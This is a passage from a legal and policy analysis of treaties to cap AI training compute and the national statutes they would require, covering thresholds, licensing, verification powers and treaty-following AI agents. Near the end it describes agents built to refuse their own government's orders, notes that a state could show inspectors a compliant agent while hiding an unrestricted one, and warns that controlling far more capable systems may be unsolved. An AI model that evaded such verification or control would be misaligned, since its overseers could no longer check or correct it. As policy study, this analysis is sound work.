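Lack of incentive therefore looks like a larger obstacle to passing a law than lack of capacity, at least in states with a working parliament. Lack of capacity matters more in the poorest states and for enforcement everywhere. This conclusion is tentative because neither FATF nor the ozone treaty used only help with some states and only penalties with others, which would have been the best way to compare their effects.

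### Where AI differs

Both regimes had to reach almost every country, because money can move through any bank and any factory can use CFCs. But frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. A grey list of a hundred states without AI laws would mostly pressure governments that have no frontier developer to regulate. The two governments that matter most would be the hardest to punish, and FATF's gentle treatment of the United States suggests that an AI grey list might not put much pressure on it either.

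The United States and China both have the capacity to write an AI law. The United States can hire experts and has most of the leading companies to consult. A fund like the ozone treaty's might help smaller countries test models or investigate accidents, but it would do little to persuade Washington or Beijing.

Ozone protection also became profitable for some of the companies it restricted. DuPont, an American firm and the world's largest CFC producer, could sell the replacements. It came to support a phase-out in 1988, after the ozone hole over Antarctica had made the danger hard to deny. An AI developer that delays a model for safety tests has no obvious substitute to sell in the meantime. Governments also see AI, unlike CFCs, as a source of military and economic power, and they may fear a rival's progress more than a penalty for breaking the rules.

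A state that ignores FATF risks losing access to foreign finance, which gives it a reason to legislate. With AI, some countries have an incentive not to. Britain's business secretary argues that his country could lose access to the best AI models if it passes a law.

The biggest difference may be that AI rules can't rely on banks, which routinely check their customers and can refuse to deal with them. The closest equivalents are the companies that supply computing power. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train leading models, and a few American firms rent out much of the world's cloud computing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. A government could go further and let suppliers sell large amounts of computing power only to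 customers in countries with an adequate AI safety law, which would give other countries a reason to pass one.

These suppliers would make awkward enforcers. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and develop models, so they would be checking their competitors. Nvidia would lose sales whenever it turned a customer away. Once someone had downloaded a model, suppliers could do little except limit the computing power available to run it. A small country's banks have few alternatives to dollars and euros, but China is building its own chip industry, and a threat to cut off American chips becomes less effective as Chinese ones improve.

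## Proposed treaties to limit advanced AI and the laws they would need

Chips are also central to the proposed treaties on advanced AI, most of which would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model. These proposals come from researchers and campaign groups, not governments. They cover in detail what states should forbid and how other states would check compliance, but include much less about the national laws that would bind companies.

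### The conditional AI safety treaty

Miotti and Wasil (2023) borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Several others followed. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed them in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest, so people who want a threshold can still disagree widely about which models it should cover.

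Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty of their own, which would allow development above a threshold to continue under certain conditions. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold, test each model during training and decide whether its risks were acceptable. Auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used.

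None of the proposal's provisions requires a state to legislate. The closest is that "States parties will bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", including by pausing a model's development. Yet enforcement may require new legislation. Britain's institute, for example, could not order a pause until Parliament gave it the power.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. It would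 also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would run the system through a council in which each has a veto.

Three of the draft's clauses matter most for national law:

- Article I: each party "prohibits and prevents all such development" within its jurisdiction.
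- Article IV: each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits.
- Article IX: each party creates or empowers an agency to punish prohibited research, and "enacts or amends legal statutes as necessary" for those penalties.

Only Article IX explicitly requires states to legislate, and only on penalties for research. Articles I and IV imply legislation, since a government would almost certainly need a law to forbid a company from training a model. But the Biological Weapons Convention also tells states to "prohibit and prevent", and decades later many of its parties had no specific penalties. In the version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article IX uses the more usual treaty wording "shall enact or amend", but it too covers only research penalties. Drafters could extend the duty to the training limits, chip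 rules and inspections by adding one sentence.

The draft's deadlines make the omission more serious. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must find every cluster above the limit, list its chips and move them into monitored facilities. The United States took more than two and a half years to pass its act and issue regulations for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that ratified MIRI's treaty first and legislated afterwards would probably be in breach within four months. An appendix more realistically allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

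MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a slower route, in which the United States and China would start tracking chips and research at home before negotiating any limits. If they passed reporting laws to do this, much of the legislation needed for a treaty would already exist when it took effect.

### Finke on ending an agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training, and examines how that limit should end. It recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within those five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier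 data centre so far took around four months, so the parties would have time to react if an outsider started building one.

The subject of Finke's paper affects how a parliament should write the statute, although the paper is not a treaty text and contains no duty to legislate. If an act contains a fixed limit, developers must keep obeying it even after the treaty's limit rises or the treaty ends. Parliament could make the act expire when the country leaves the treaty, but that would let ministers end a criminal law by giving notice of withdrawal. It would be safer to require a vote in parliament to repeal the act, even if developers had to wait for it.

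The conditions for raising the limit would also be hard to write into law. For example, a parliament might allow larger training runs after several years without a serious AI accident. Finke objects that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents deliberately, and that a safe record under the limit is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

### A statute for a dualist state

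Suppose Britain ratified a treaty that banned unlicensed training above a compute threshold. The act that Parliament would have to pass might look like this in outline:

1. **Definitions.** The act defines a training run, an AI chip and a covered data centre, and sets the threshold. A developer that splits a run between sites or companies must add the parts together. Further training of an existing model counts too.
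2. **Prohibition.** Nobody may start, continue, pay for or knowingly host a run above the threshold without a licence. This includes government laboratories.
3. **Licensing.** The developer applies before training, with an estimate of the computation, a plan for safety tests and evidence of good security. The authority can attach conditions, order a pause or withdraw the licence, and the developer can appeal.
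4. **Reporting by data centres.** Operators register their chips, update the register every 90 days, identify their customers and report any customer whose use approaches the threshold.
5. **Inspectors' access.** National and treaty inspectors can enter registered sites, install cameras and examine code and records. If the owner refuses, a judge can issue a warrant within hours.
6. **Confidentiality.** Inspectors may not take code or data away, and they commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets.
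7. **Penalties.** People who knowingly break the ban can go to prison, and companies pay fines based on their worldwide turnover. A court can order a company to surrender or delete an illegally trained model.
8. **Reach abroad.** The ban follows British nationals and companies everywhere. A British parent company is liable if it fails to stop a foreign subsidiary from breaking the ban.
9. **Authority and budget.** A named agency enforces the act, using money from Parliament or a levy on licence holders, and reports to Parliament every year.
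10. **Power to update.** Ministers can change the threshold, the counting rules and the definition of a chip by regulation, within limits that the act sets.

The table compares these clauses with the laws that the OPCW expects under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Clause | Closest chemical weapons measure | What has no chemical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Initial measure: definitions | Adding up a training run split between sites |
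| Prohibition | Initial measure: prohibitions | A ban that depends on the amount of computation, whatever its purpose |
| Licensing | Additional measure: licences for Schedule 1 facilities | Power to pause a model's training because of what tests reveal |
| Reporting | Initial measure: controls on chemicals and reports of their trade | Landlords reporting on their customers |
| Access | Additional measure: inspectors' access | Constant monitoring of computer use |
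| Confidentiality | Additional measure: confidentiality | Protecting a model that a thief could copy in full |
| Penalties | Initial measure: penalties | Deleting every copy of an illegal product |
| Reach abroad | Initial measure: penalties for nationals abroad | Liability for foreign subsidiaries |
| Authority and budget | Initial measure: National Authority | None, although the initial measure does not guarantee a budget |
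| Power to update | Initial measure: legal basis for regulations | Changing the main limit within days |

All seven initial measures have an equivalent in the act. The other three clauses correspond to measures that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only of states with declarable plants. Far more states might need them under MIRI's draft, because its limit is 16 chips, which MIRI says is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Even a country with no frontier developers could need rules for inspectors.

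Parliament should check how the treaty's definitions would work in a criminal trial before copying them. MIRI's draft bans the development of superintelligence, but prosecutors could rarely prove that a developer intended to build one. The draft therefore assumes this intention whenever someone exceeds the training limits without authorisation. A criminal court might reject that assumption because it makes defendants prove their innocence. The outline above avoids the problem by making the unlicensed training run itself the crime.

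Training can also involve several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. Each country would need its own law to cover the part of the operation it controls. If a subsidiary did the training, the parent company could argue that it had trained nothing itself, because the subsidiary is a separate company in law. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 offers a model. It makes a company liable for bribes paid on its behalf by associated persons, who can include subsidiaries, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them.

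Under MIRI's draft, a national licence for any run above 10^22 operations would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, even if the run were at a British university. A British court could normally review the national authority's licensing decision, but the inspectors would probably have immunity. If an inspector refused approval in order to protect an American or Chinese competitor, the university might have no remedy.

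### Why thresholds go out of date

Many models near the frontier in 2025 had been trained with only slightly more than 10^24 operations, according to Scher and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24. California, New York and South Korea all set the threshold in their frontier AI laws at 10^26 operations, so a model can be close to the frontier and still fall far below the threshold.

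In California, a company that has trained one model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer. But it only has to publish the required report for new models above the threshold, so it can release a more capable model without a report if that model falls below it. A less efficient competitor might have to publish a report for a weaker model. California counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the total, which may bring some models above the threshold. The EU is better protected because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally capable.

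Scher and colleagues also found too little public data to estimate the computation behind some models with confidence. A regulator that relied on public estimates could easily misjudge which models its law covered. It would need developers to report how much computation they use, starting well below the level that requires a licence.

MIRI's limit of 10^24 is a hundred times lower than California's, so it would cover far more models at first. But it would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would then take 10^24 / 3^t operations after t years:

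- After 17 months, about 2 × 10^23. A parliament that took as long to amend its act as Congress took over chemical weapons would have a limit nearly five times too high.
- After about four years and two months, 10^22. A developer could then match the models that the treaty was meant to prevent without asking anyone's approval.

If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the second point would come after about two and a half years. The limit on chips would weaken at the same rate. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 operations but only a week to perform 10^22.

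The draft treaty tries to slow gains in training efficiency by banning research into them, but such research is harder to detect than a large data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue an alternative approach to AI unnoticed. A national statute would therefore still need a way to lower its computing threshold.

### Fixed numbers, delegated numbers and capability tests

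A number in the act itself has parliament's full approval, and developers can easily find out what the law forbids, but only another act can change it. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature must still pass them.

Parliament can instead let a minister or agency set the threshold. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise the treaty's threshold, and they cite researchers who think thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limit immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. Few parliaments could amend an act before such a change expired, so to apply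 it in time, a statute would need to delegate the threshold or refer directly to the treaty's current limit.

The main objection to letting ministers change the threshold is that it weakens parliamentary control over who needs a licence and who commits a crime. A minister could make a lawful project illegal overnight on the advice of an international body. A minister under pressure from industry could also raise the threshold so high that the ban covered nobody.

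Legislatures already delegate similar decisions about drugs. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, with criminal penalties for making them. The Court accepted this because Congress had set the conditions for a ban. An AI act could likewise set conditions for changing its threshold. A minister could lower the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after forty days unless parliament approved it. Raising the threshold would require a parliamentary vote first.

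This would preserve some control, though less than it seems. British ministers used a similar procedure for COVID-19 lockdown rules, and Parliament sometimes voted on rules that ministers had already replaced. In the United States, the lower threshold could expire unless Congress confirmed it by law, but Congress could not let one house cancel it, because the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983.

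Lowering the threshold can also affect a training run that has already started. The act should let the authority order a pause, but punish the developer only for continuing after the order. Otherwise the act would criminalize training that was legal at the time.

A capability test would match the danger better than a count of operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but they note that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. A test could therefore show that a model was too dangerous to create only after the developer had created it. Finke adds that nobody has defined capability levels in a way that would withstand attempts to evade the definition.

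Capability tests would also be hard to use as evidence in court, partly because small changes to a test's wording can change its result. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test of that dangerous ability, but isn't necessarily dangerous if it passes. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

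The most workable statute would probably use a compute threshold to determine who had to apply for a licence and tests during training to determine whether the run could continue, as in the treaty Scholefield and colleagues designed. Because a model near the frontier can need much less computation than the threshold, the statute should also let a regulator bring in capable models below it, as the European Commission can.

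### Legal powers for verification

Other governments would want proof that a country was enforcing its limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways to provide this proof in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They found that most methods needed years of development, but that physical access to data centres could often replace missing technology. This makes national law more important, because inspectors need a legal right to enter a building that could be photographed by satellite without permission.

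| Method | What it can show | National legal powers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Where large data centres are | Usually none, except to stop owners hiding them |
| Chip sales records | Who bought the chips | To demand the records and share them abroad |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether the declared chips are still there | To enter, install equipment and obtain warrants |
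| Repeating samples of a data centre's work | Whether its logs are accurate | To demand logs, code and data, despite privacy and secrecy rules |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips cannot easily train a large model together | To order changes to private equipment |
| Tracking devices on chips | Where the chips are, and perhaps what they are doing | To set rules for manufacturers and punish tampering |
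| Interviews with researchers | Whether a secret project exists | To summon witnesses, with protection against self-incrimination |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden chips, training or research | To ban retaliation and override secrecy agreements |

MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If the owner refused consent, an American judge might not grant a search warrant in time, or at all. An AI act could put specialist judges on call, but the constitutional limits on searches would still apply.

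Moving chips would affect property rights. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take private property for public use and pay for it, as the Constitution allows. Most owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, which would reduce the cost. But a state that left the treaty would have to destroy its large clusters or send them abroad, and compensating a major cloud company could cost billions of dollars.

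The draft also makes secrecy agreements "void and unenforceable" if they prevent someone from reporting a violation. A court in a monist state could perhaps apply this clause directly, because it is precise and settles a dispute between an employer and an employee. Britain would need an act of Parliament to give the clause effect. It would also need one to grant the asylum that the draft promises to whistleblowers and their families, unless existing immigration law already allowed it.

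Some of these powers would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong. The draft suggests monitoring the employment of researchers who used to work on restricted subjects. In Europe, a researcher could challenge this as a breach of privacy. A government would have a better defence if the statute limited who could see the records and how long the agency kept them.

### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

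Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They reason as follows:

1. Many experts think there is some risk that AI will cause extinction, though they disagree about how large it is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible.
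3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies even without an AI treaty.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including uncertain ones.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Case law gives the argument some support, because a human rights court can find a state in breach for failing to legislate properly. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people in nearby houses. It held that the right to life requires states to have laws that regulate dangerous activities. In 2024 the same court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because its climate legislation was inadequate.

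The claim about the precautionary principle is weaker. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether it was part of general international law. The risk in Istanbul was much more specific, since an expert report had warned of a methane explosion two years before it happened. A government could also argue that strict limits on AI might delay new medicines, which would also lead to deaths.

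Even if the argument is right, it would give a judge little to enforce. A general duty to regulate contains no threshold, licence or penalty, and a government could claim to meet it with a weak law, as many have done under the Biological Weapons Convention. The argument also has the least force in the United States and China, where it matters most. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty protecting the right to life but declared that its substantive articles are not self-executing. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. The argument probably has the best prospects in Europe, where people can take their governments to a human rights court, but few frontier developers are based there.

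### Treaty-following AI agents

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a different approach, in which AI agents would generally obey the government that deploys them but refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. For example, such an agent would refuse a defence ministry's order to organise a secret training run above the treaty's limit. The paper calls this a "self-executing" commitment, although software would apply the treaty rather than a judge.

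A state could partly avoid the implementation gap by configuring its AI agents to follow a new treaty. The agents would start complying as soon as engineers had configured them, without waiting for parliament or an inspector. Other governments might also trust the state's promise more if they could check how the agents worked.

Inspectors would have to check that the state was using treaty-following agents. A government could show inspectors one of these agents while running an unrestricted one on a military computer. Finding the second agent would require much the same access as finding a secret training run.

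The technology may also fail for much more capable AI systems, where states need it most. Scher and Thiergart thought that with a few years of research, developers could probably make the AI systems of 2024 refuse to violate international agreements. They warned that for much more capable systems, this could be as hard as making AI reliably follow human intentions in general. If so, a treaty that relied on this technology to prevent uncontrollable AI would work only if governments could already control AI.

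The agents would also have to interpret the treaty. A numerical limit on training is fairly clear, but MIRI's draft also bans research that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose AI. An American agent and a Chinese one could each interpret those words in its own government's favour. *Treaty-Following AI* considers special rules of interpretation and a tribunal to settle disputes, both of which the states would have to negotiate.

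The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later, even though they train most frontier models. A government could require treaty-following agents in its own contracts, but it would need another clause in the statute to make every developer use them.
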